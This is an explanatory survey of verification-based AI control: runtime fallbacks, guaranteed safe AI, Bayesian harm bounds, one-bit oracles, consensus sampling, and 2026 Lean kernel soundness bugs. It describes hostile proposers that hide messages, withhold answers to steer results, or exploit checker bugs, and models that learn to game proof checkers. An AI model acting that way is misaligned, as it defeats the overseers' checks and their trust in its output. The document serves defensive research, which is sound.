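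The braking proof holds only if the safe controller can stop the car. Backing away is a safe fallback only if the space behind the drone is clear, which a forward-facing camera cannot show.

Other researchers first certify where the fallback works. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system for a path-following mobile robot. The system computes the region from which a fallback can recover, updates this region as conditions change, and can switch between several fallbacks, which gives the untrusted controller more room to operate. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on physical hardware. The robot remained safe when they introduced faults and when they used a controller trained by imitation.

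A shield enforces only what its specification covers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing driving filters focus on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A vehicle could meet all these requirements and still take a turn that leaves it without enough fuel to finish its mission.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this approach to AI systems powerful enough to cause catastrophes. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification, according to the world model. The specification should state how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err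 on the side of caution.

Alongside their scale for verifiers, they rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Their scale for specifications runs from none, through hand-written rules for limited properties at Level 3, to a complete account of everything people might want at Level 7.

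For a self-driving car, they suggest a detailed rulebook for planned scenarios and a smaller set of core safety rules for a backup system that makes weaker assumptions about the road. Monitors check whether the main model's assumptions still hold, so they could detect the wet road and hand control to the backup. The backup has to bring the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

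The guarantee also weakens over time. If the world model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that confidence in a proof covering n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten steps a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, this bound is 96% after an hour and 42% after a day. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version of Simplex that looks only a few steps ahead and, like the braking monitor, checks that the fallback can still recover.

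### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to test this approach. It aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". One part would have funded a dedicated team to develop machine learning for this purpose.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the selection of that team. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon without its help, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have succeeded. The programme turned to building a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. As a demonstration, Dalrymple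 favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

Nora Ammann, the programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a successor to Dalrymple's original thesis. The programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. Ammann's second reason for the change was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components such as the seL4 kernel could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

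Faster AI progress made it less urgent to fund a better proposer, but someone still has to supply the specification and the world model. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in these two as AI does more of the proof work. The programme is funding tools that help people audit both, for instance by revealing hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Starting with software also makes the modelling easier, because a programming language has much more precise rules than a city street. Physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup remain a later goal of the programme, which is due to end in 2027.

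### Bounding harm when the right model is unknown

The braking monitor relied on a single figure for the brakes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a decider that considers many possible world models, called theories. Each theory has a prior and a posterior probability and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action.

Suppose there are three theories, that the road is dry, wet or icy. They start with equal probabilities, which become 90%, 9% and 1% after some observations. At a gap of 52 m, full acceleration is safe on the dry road but leads to a collision on the other two, so the average probability of harm is 10%. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, which here is 100% because a collision is certain if the road is wet.

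Theories are ranked by posterior probability, and a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the wet road is kept, because its probability of 9% is about an eleventh of the combined 99%, but the icy road is dropped. The car then needs a gap of 53.5 m. With α = 0.005, the icy road is kept too, and the car needs 208 m.

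Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. While it is on the list, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest that any theory on the list gives. The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise, on average, as data arrive. By an extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences, the chance that this number ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's posterior probability stays above δ times its prior, and so above α. That is enough to keep the theory on the list, because the combined probability in the test can never exceed 1.

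In the road example, each prior is 1/3, so α = 0.05 gives a confidence of about 85% and α = 0.005 gives about 98.5%. The guarantee requires exact posterior probabilities and a countable set of theories that includes the true one, with a prior above zero. The observations need not be independent.

The experiment in the same paper shows how much the caution can reduce reward. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten levers, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start. The decider rejected few actions when α was close to 1, which led to frequent explosions, and almost all actions when α was close to 0, which left few explosions but little reward. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

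Considering several theories does help with one kind of tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both fit the data equally well, so more data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are very likely to remain under consideration. If tampering with the sensors counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm, the decider can block the first attempt.

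### What a failed search shows

Theories about anything complicated are too numerous for a computer to examine one by one. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio therefore proposes training a neural network to search for plausible theories that predict harm. This makes the network a proposer and its theories the candidates.

When the network finds a theory that predicts harm, trusted code can calculate how much and compare how well the theory and its known rivals explain the data. If the theory passes these checks, there is good reason to block the action. A mistake here makes the system too cautious. A failed search does not justify approving the action, because the network may have missed such a theory or withheld it. Similarly, harmless samples from a hostile network do not show that harm is absent.

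Bengio likewise argues that including an incorrect theory may lead the decider to reject a safe action, but missing a plausible one could make it confidently wrong about harm. Drawing more theories from the same network does not reveal the missing theory, because the network gives it a very low probability. Bengio suggests a more exploratory search and a system that includes the theories in the scientific literature. The system might then miss only theories that people have also missed.

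Bengio replies more broadly in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the estimates can converge to the true posterior probabilities as computing power grows, without unlimited data, so more powerful computers could make AI safer. But this is another guarantee in the limit, and it assumes that training rewards the network for finding the missing theories. More computing power does not help if a network withholds a theory on purpose. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimate of risk.

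Approval requires evidence that covers every plausible theory. With only three kinds of road, trusted code can check them all. For a larger collection, a network could supply a proof that no plausible theory predicts harm above the permitted level. Bengio considers this better than sampling. He credits Dalrymple with the idea of a certificate that divides the theories into groups and bounds the risk in each. Such a certificate would still cover only the theories in the collection.

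### Whether anyone can specify harm

All these methods require a formal account of harm and its causes. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time analysing specific threats directly.

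*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. It proposes using the approach in areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, it may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Assuming 4 m/s² of braking on both wet and dry roads is a similar simplification.

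The two sides disagree about how far such simplifications can go. One proposal would require proof that each sequence made by a DNA synthesis machine is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The response suggests a narrower test of whether any of a virus's proteins could help the virus enter a human cell. This would be easier to model, but the response admits that it would also block some helpful gene therapies. The test also leaves out other dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin.

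Advocates expect AI to make the modelling much faster. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes assistants that would draft parts of a model, suggest changes and find counterexamples, while human experts audit the result. It rejects full automation because a misaligned assistant could introduce errors into the model. The speed and skill of human auditors would therefore limit how much AI could safely contribute.

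With a reliable fallback, people need to specify less, because the verifier only has to check that recovery remains possible. This works for a car that can stop, but no comparable fallback can undo the effects of advice someone has already followed. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI were limited to formally verifiable tasks.

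Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called useful models of this kind infeasible and argued that monitoring would be pointless if a real guarantee existed. But monitoring is still useful because the guarantee is conditional. The braking proof, for example, assumes a dry road, so a monitor that detects a wet road shows that the proof no longer applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the network, in a form that people cannot read or check. The decider would then have to rely on the network's own predictions about what its actions will do.

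## What the proposer can still influence

A sound decider never accepts a wrong answer, but many questions have more than one right answer, and the proposer determines which one the user receives. Suppose 2^20 (about a million) programs of a certain length satisfy a user's specification. A network that can find them all determines which one the user runs. Picking one takes 20 yes-or-no choices, so the network controls up to 20 bits of the result, and it can also return nothing.

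These programs all meet the specification but may differ in anything it leaves open, such as how they handle an input it doesn't mention. A hostile proposer would pick the one that is worst for the user. This influence adds up across requests, so a network asked for fifty such programs has up to 1,000 bits of choice.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that a model can hide a message in ordinary-looking text or images so well that provably nobody can detect it from the output alone. Planted security flaws in long programs can be similarly hard to find. Checking each accepted answer for signs of bad intent therefore does not solve the problem. Giving the network fewer choices is safer.

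### The provability oracle

The most drastic restriction is to release a single bit. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches this design through a dialogue between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob, who doubts it. Alice suggests ever tighter confinement, from a sealed chamber on the Moon to answers of a few bits, delivered at a fixed time. Bob objects that a few bits are still dangerous if people use them to choose between two plans for the world's future.

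In Alice's final version, people write down a theorem in advance. The AI sends a proof, based on the standard axioms of set theory, to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this "might actually work". The verifier outputs 1 only if the theorem has a proof, so the AI can decide whether to answer but not what the answer is.

Bob still calls the system useless. When Alice proposes asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world. He wants a system that could, for instance, protect people from other, less restricted AIs. He grants that some fields of mathematics might advance by decades, but says his own field, the theory of safe AI, would advance by only a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they need. Alice suggests that the AI could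 propose the theorems too, and Bob replies that this gives it a rich output channel again. It could outline a framework for building AI, put a trap in the framework, and still prove only true statements about it.

Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes a related design with a wider channel. An untrusted AI runs inside an encrypted box and may submit the code of one other AI to an arbiter. If the arbiter certifies the new AI as friendly, it replaces the old one and sends a single message out of the box. The arbiter would need a test for friendliness, and the untrusted AI would still choose which passing AI to submit.

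### The charge of uselessness in 2026

Alice's example is no longer hypothetical. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. He made the proof with the company's Claude models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

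The checking resembled Alice's design. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. They worked from an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not reach them.

This was one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems that it had posed to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the released results came with a complete Lean certificate, although nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mathematics has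 plenty of theorems that people can write down in advance.

But Bob had already conceded that mathematics would advance, and his complaint was about what follows from that. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. He expected some uses to appear once mathematicians understood the new ideas, but nobody can learn those ideas from a bare "yes". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls human understanding the real product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. Anyone who wants that understanding has to study the proof or have an AI explain it, and both give the proposer a wide channel again.

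A one-bit answer is more useful when people, rather than the network, supply the object it describes. Suppose programmers write an operating-system kernel and a specification, then ask whether the code meets the specification. Many users would find a checked "yes" useful even if the verifier destroys the proof, though this falls short of Bob's standard.

AI safety still has too few well-posed theorems. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from September 2026, one participant described many of the field's problems as ill-defined or intractable, and said that someone must formalise them without losing their relevance to AI. Another had just published a collection of problems for mathematicians to work on, based on more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated. Such a list may help, but it also lets the AI suggest what to prove, which Bob warned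 about.

### Withheld answers

The October release also shows how much influence a hostile proposer could gain by withholding answers. There are about 2^1,780 ways to choose 372 problems out of 4,000, so a system that could solve all 4,000 but revealed only 372 answers would have up to 1,780 bits of choice, even if each answer were a single checked bit. Proof checking does not rule out this kind of influence, though this does not imply that OpenAI's model held anything back.

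Users cannot force an answer, since the network may really have failed to find one. They can fix the full list of questions beforehand, so that the network cannot change the next question by staying silent. They can also release every answer at a set time, so that its timing carries no information. If they act only when the network has answered every question, its influence falls to one bit, which is whether they act, but a single hard problem then blocks the whole list.

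### From theorems to solutions

The one-bit design works for any problem in NP. The network supplies a certificate, and the verifier checks it, reports "yes" if it is valid, and discards it. A commenter on Arbital, the website that hosted Yudkowsky's dialogue, pointed out that the provability oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good satisfiability solver. Such a solver determines whether a formula can be made true by some assignment of true or false to its variables.

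Such an *NP oracle* can confirm only "yes" answers. An oracle based on interactive proofs can also confirm "no" answers, in principle for every problem in PSPACE, but acting as the prover may take the network far more work than finding the answer.

The ability to confirm a "no" matters most when the user needs the solution itself. Another comment on the dialogue suggests extracting the solution bit by bit, by asking whether any solution starts with 1, or with 0. Suppose a formula has the solutions 011, 101 and 110. The user asks an NP oracle whether any solution starts with 0. The network gives no answer, so the user asks about 1 and receives a "yes". The network then gives no answer about 10 but confirms 11, which leads the user to 110. It could have led the user to any of the three solutions by withholding different answers, so the one-bit limit does not reduce its control over which solution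 the user finds.

With interactive proofs, the user rules out 0 as the first digit only after accepting a proof that no solution starts with 0. That claim is false because 011 is a solution, so a hostile network has only a tiny chance of getting it accepted. Otherwise, the only solution the user can reach is 011, the first in numerical order.

### One acceptable answer

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies protocols of this type, in which each question has one *canonical* answer. If the proposer is honest, the decider outputs the canonical answer with probability at least 2/3. With any other proposer, it outputs either the canonical answer or nothing, again with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the protocol brings both probabilities close to 1.

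Sometimes a canonical answer is easy to define and check. A decider that requires any two factors whose product is 30 will accept 2 × 15, 3 × 10 or 5 × 6. If it requires all the prime factors in increasing order, with a certificate that each one is prime, it will accept only 2, 3, 5. It should discard the certificates after checking them, since the network may have been able to choose among several valid ones.

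For harder problems, the protocol may need many rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues noted that sumcheck can prove that a solution is the first in order, but the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. They also proved that a fixed number of rounds is unlikely to be enough for the hardest problems in NP, because that would contradict a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. A fixed number is enough for finding the first way to match the points of two networks so that their links agree. For problems already solvable in polynomial time, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which checking that an answer is canonical takes much less work than the best known way of finding one.

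A canonical rule, such as taking the first valid program in alphabetical order, stops the network from selecting a harmful program, but the program the rule picks may be harmful by accident. The rule also makes the answer predictable, so it is unsuitable for choosing encryption keys.

### Drawing the answer at random

Exact sampling lets the answer vary without letting the network influence it. In ideal rejection sampling, the proposal distribution cancels out, so accepted answers follow the target distribution exactly. If the target gives 2^20 valid programs equal probability, the network cannot make any of them more likely than the others. Checking certificates does not provide this guarantee, because all 2^20 programs would pass and the network could still determine which one the user receives.

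The network can still slow the sampling with a bad proposal. If the decider stops after a fixed number of attempts, the network also affects whether the user gets an answer.

This requires trusted code to evaluate the target for every candidate, at least up to a constant factor. If the target gives all valid programs equal weight, the code must determine whether a program is valid without relying on a proof from the network. Suppose four programs are valid, but the network supplies a proof for only one. The decider has to treat the other three as invalid, so it always returns the program the network selected.

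Trusted code can easily check a proposed solution to a formula. According to *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014), Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank showed in 1998 that a fast randomised algorithm with access to an NP oracle can either draw a solution, with every solution equally likely, or report failure. Both the "yes" and "no" answers from the oracle must be correct, so an untrusted network in its place would have to prove both kinds of answer.

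A slower method requires proofs from the network instead of trusting it. For the formula with solutions 011, 101 and 110, the network uses sumcheck to prove that exactly one solution starts with 0. Trusted code then sets the first bit to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 1 with probability 2/3. The network and the trusted code repeat these steps for each remaining bit, so each solution is chosen with probability 1/3.

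The network may make an attempt fail depending on the random choices it sees. In a single attempt, this cannot raise any solution's probability above its target, because the network can only turn solutions into failures. But if the user restarts after each failure, the network can keep forcing failures until a particular solution comes up. With at most R attempts, no solution can have more than R times its target probability, so the decider needs a strict limit on restarts. Ordinary rejection sampling avoids the problem if the network has to commit to its proposal before trusted code makes any draws.

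Practical samplers are often only approximately uniform. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) presents UniGen, an algorithm that keeps each solution's probability within a factor of 1 + ε of the uniform probability. With ε = 3, for example, no solution is more than four times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling.

### Consensus sampling

Nobody can write down a target distribution for safe advice. Kalai and colleagues construct one from a group of k models, assuming that at least s of them are safe but not knowing which. Their algorithm, *consensus sampling*, repeats two steps for up to R rounds:

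1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

If no round produces an accepted response, the algorithm abstains. A response that only one model would give is therefore very unlikely to pass.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the hostile one always gives a harmful response.

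| Response | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.1995 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The last column gives the probability that a single round returns each response. Using the response of a randomly chosen model would cause harm 33% of the time. With five rounds of consensus sampling, the probability of harm is 0.23%, and the algorithm abstains 7.7% of the time.

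The general bound follows from the last column. The average of the s smallest probabilities is never more than the average over the s safe models. Adding this up over all harmful responses and R rounds shows that the probability of harm is at most R times the safe models' average probability of harm. In the example, the bound is 5 × 0.001, or 0.5%. The general bound holds for every definition of harm, so nobody has to specify what counts as harmful.

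The bound also limits how many bits of influence the hostile models have. Kalai and colleagues proved that the algorithm is equivalent to one that draws R responses from the safe models and lets the hostile models affect only which one it returns, or whether it abstains. That is a choice among R + 1 options, or log₂(R + 1) bits. When R = 3, this is 2 bits per response, compared with 20 for the choice among programs. The influence still adds up over many responses.

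The algorithm abstains less often when the safe models *overlap* more. Overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each response. In the example, it is 0.8. Kalai and colleagues calculate that with two safe models out of three and an overlap of at least 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. It takes 29 rounds to bring this bound below 5%, which raises the limit on harm to 29 times the safe models' average. They also prove that no other method can abstain less without weakening its worst-case guarantee.

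Two safe models can overlap very little on long texts. If each makes 500 choices between two tokens, and one picks the first token 50% of the time and the other 60%, their overlap is only about 2.4%. If the third model is hostile and never produces texts like theirs, it takes about 250 rounds to have a 95% chance of getting an answer. With 1,000 choices, it takes more than 4,000 rounds. Real models may overlap more because, for example, a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep using it. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way. They expect more overlap in tightly constrained tasks, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

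The image experiment with consensus sampling did not test this difficulty, because two of the sources were ordinary samples from the same image generator and so overlapped completely. A third source hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number over 30 prompts, but with so few prompts the true rate could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

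The guarantee also depends on having s models that are safe on the prompt. To break it with a hidden trigger, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models. Prompts that cause unsafe responses from many models at once are a greater problem, and Kalai and colleagues say the method needs better safety training to deal with them. As with the other samplers, trusted code must draw the responses and compute the probabilities. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes an extension that records acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and uses them to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

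To increase overlap, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards a common target. One candidate target is the distribution of a small, trusted language model, restricted to valid proofs of a given theorem. Trusted code can evaluate this target up to a constant, because it is proportional to the small model's probability for proofs that pass the checker and zero for everything else. A large, untrusted network could then propose proofs that the small model would almost never generate. With ideal rejection sampling, the large network would have no influence over which valid proof the user received. But the mismatch between the two models may make this practical only for short proofs, or for a large network whose output distribution is very close to the small model's.

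## When the trusted part is wrong

A sound decider never accepts a false claim, even from a hostile proposer, but bugs in the code can make a decider unsound. In 2026 people began using AI models to look for bugs in proof checkers and found many.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

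On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both wrongly accepted it, for unrelated reasons. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a certain kind of definition. nanoda made that check but failed to verify a different detail. In Kumar's proof, the part that Lean's kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

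On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported it. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for that version, the exploit worked even against Comparator, the tool that checks whether a network has proved the user's own theorem. The theorem was the right one, but Comparator relies on the kernel, which contained the fault.

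Lean's developers had already patched another kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, made twelve changes to the kernel's checks. Five of them, including the two July patches, fixed definite soundness bugs, and two of those bugs affected people who relied on Comparator without a second checker. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of "False", two in the kernel and one in the software that manages its memory. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

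That makes eight soundness bugs repaired in a month. Other proof assistants have had them too. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a commentary on the Collatz case, says Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and acknowledges that someone may discover "a new and monstrous bug" in it tomorrow.

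### Why failure rates do not multiply

According to Lean's September release notes, triggering the three August bugs requires a deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, but not for people who check only their own work. This is why a checker's good track record gives so little protection against a hostile proposer.

Lean's users have formalised more than 270,000 theorems. If every one of them were known to be true, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the kernel accepts a false theorem less than once in 90,000 times. But this figure would apply only to theorems from the same source, written by people who were trying to be right. A hostile proposer searches for the rare input on which the kernel fails, and once it has found one, it can submit that input every time.

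A second checker gives less protection against a hostile proposer than against accidental errors. Suppose each of two checkers accepts one in a million of the flawed proofs that people write by accident. If their failures are independent, both accept only one flawed proof in a trillion. These odds don't apply to a hostile proposer, which can look for a bug in each checker and then build a single proof that exploits both, as Kumar's did. The search times add rather than multiply, so if finding a usable bug takes 1,000 hours for each checker, finding both takes about 2,000 hours, plus the time needed to combine them.

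Repeating Freivalds's test for matrix products makes an error less likely. Each round uses new random numbers that the proposer could not have known, so the chances of error multiply. A proof checker normally uses no random numbers, so running it again will only repeat any wrong answer.

Some bugs also appear in more than one checker. Although nanoda was written separately from Lean's kernel, it accepted a false proof based on one of the August bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because that part of its code was adapted from the official code. However, nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from another August bug. A second checker therefore makes an attack harder, but nobody can calculate how much harder from the two failure rates.

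Developers often train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. This also rewards any trick that makes Lean accept an invalid proof, so a model can learn such tricks without any intent to deceive.

### Making checkers harder to fool

One response is to simplify the kernel. Several of the bugs involved inductive types, which let users define new kinds of object such as lists and trees. Joachim Breitner of the Lean team developed a tool, lean-inductive-models, that takes steps towards translating these definitions into simpler ones that a simpler kernel could check. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

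Another response is to run several independent kernels and investigate any disagreement. This would have worked in the Collatz case for anyone with an up-to-date nanoda, because its developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report. Users of this method have to keep every checker current.

A third option is to prove the checker correct. Kumar co-authored Candle, a checker with such a proof, and used the Collatz stunt to help launch a company that relies on it. Lean's developers and users are trying to prove lean4lean, a checker for Lean, correct, but its treatment of inductive types has not been fully formalized. They are also writing the proof in Lean, so a bug in the existing kernel could in principle cause it to accept a flawed proof.

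Developers also share test cases. The Lean team adds exploits to its permanent tests so that a fixed bug cannot return unnoticed, and a public "kernel arena" brings competing kernels together. These tests cover known exploits but don't show how many remain undiscovered.

Specialists disagree about whether these defences will be enough. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, two of them bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max, who works on security and formal methods, expects this to happen because AI training often produces models that cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean code, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks experts would spot an exploit within 48 hours. They can examine a suspect proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel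 tends to look odd when examined another way. For example, writing out Kumar's faulty definition as ordinary Lean source produces an error before the kernel checks it.

Thomas worries most about exploits buried in very large proofs. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, puts Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem at 13 million lines. At that size, people have to rely on automated searches for suspicious code.

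### A verified program with two bugs

Even a perfect checker guarantees only what the theorem states. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, with little human help, and they also proved a theorem about it. As de Moura explained, the theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

Gopinathan tested lean-zip before he worked on the Collatz bug, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code on more than 105 million test inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

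One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. A tiny malformed archive could crash the program if it falsely listed an enormous file. Nobody had written a specification for this part, so there was nothing to prove about it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and it could corrupt memory. A proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

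The theorem also permits useless programs, such as a compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged. lean-zip isn't like this, since it also passed zlib's existing tests and has further proofs about its components. But a hostile proposer could supply the useless pair if the theorem were the only requirement.

Users can enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean's kernel normally works through each calculation in a proof, but a user can choose to run compiled code instead. This is faster, but the compiler must then be correct too. Trail of Bits described a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its mathematical definition. That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean listed the extra assumption among the proof's axioms, where anyone could have seen it.

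### Proofs of the wrong theorem

The theorem statement may contain a mistake, in which case a correct proof establishes something other than what was intended. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined a popular set of competition problems and found 16 that could not be proved as written. The causes included missing brackets and the wrong function from Lean's library. Leaving out the brackets in 1/(2x), for example, gives 1/2·x, which at x = 3 equals 3/2 instead of 1/6.

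A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it impossible. Every attempt to prove an impossible theorem fails, which draws attention to the mistake, but a theorem that is too easy gets a valid certificate. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a car stops in time at every speed from 30 to 50 km/h, but writes the condition as "above 50 and below 30". No speed meets both conditions, so the theorem is true whether or not the car stops in time. A simple safeguard is to require an example that meets the theorem's conditions, which would reveal the mistake here because no such speed exists.

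AI models can help find such errors. In the audit for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), an AI model compares each Lean statement with the original paper. The model can also look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, since the main theorem of a leading journal article should not have one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses a separate prompt for each category of error, such as a formal statement that contradicts the written solution, and has the model flag doubtful cases for review. An audit that finds no errors does not show that the statement is right.

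### Errors in sampling code

A sampler needs correct code for the target and proposal densities, a sound source of random numbers, and a correct acceptance rule. An error in any of them can change the results even when no individual sample looks wrong.

In the earlier two-state Metropolis-Hastings chain, the network proposes moves from A to B with probability 0.9 and from B to A with probability 0.1. If a programmer accidentally swaps these two numbers in the acceptance rule, the chain spends about 1.2% of its time in A instead of 50%. The chain can also go wrong if the network can predict the next random number, because the network can then choose a proposal distribution for which that number selects a particular outcome, even while reporting every probability accurately.

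Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams warned in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) that faulty Markov chain code often produces plausible samples. They tested their own code with a method that John Geweke published in 2004, which compares two ways of generating pairs of hidden values and data:

1. Draw a hidden value from the prior, then draw data given that value. Start afresh for every pair.
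2. Start with one such pair. Update the hidden value with the sampler under test, draw new data given the updated value, and keep repeating both steps.

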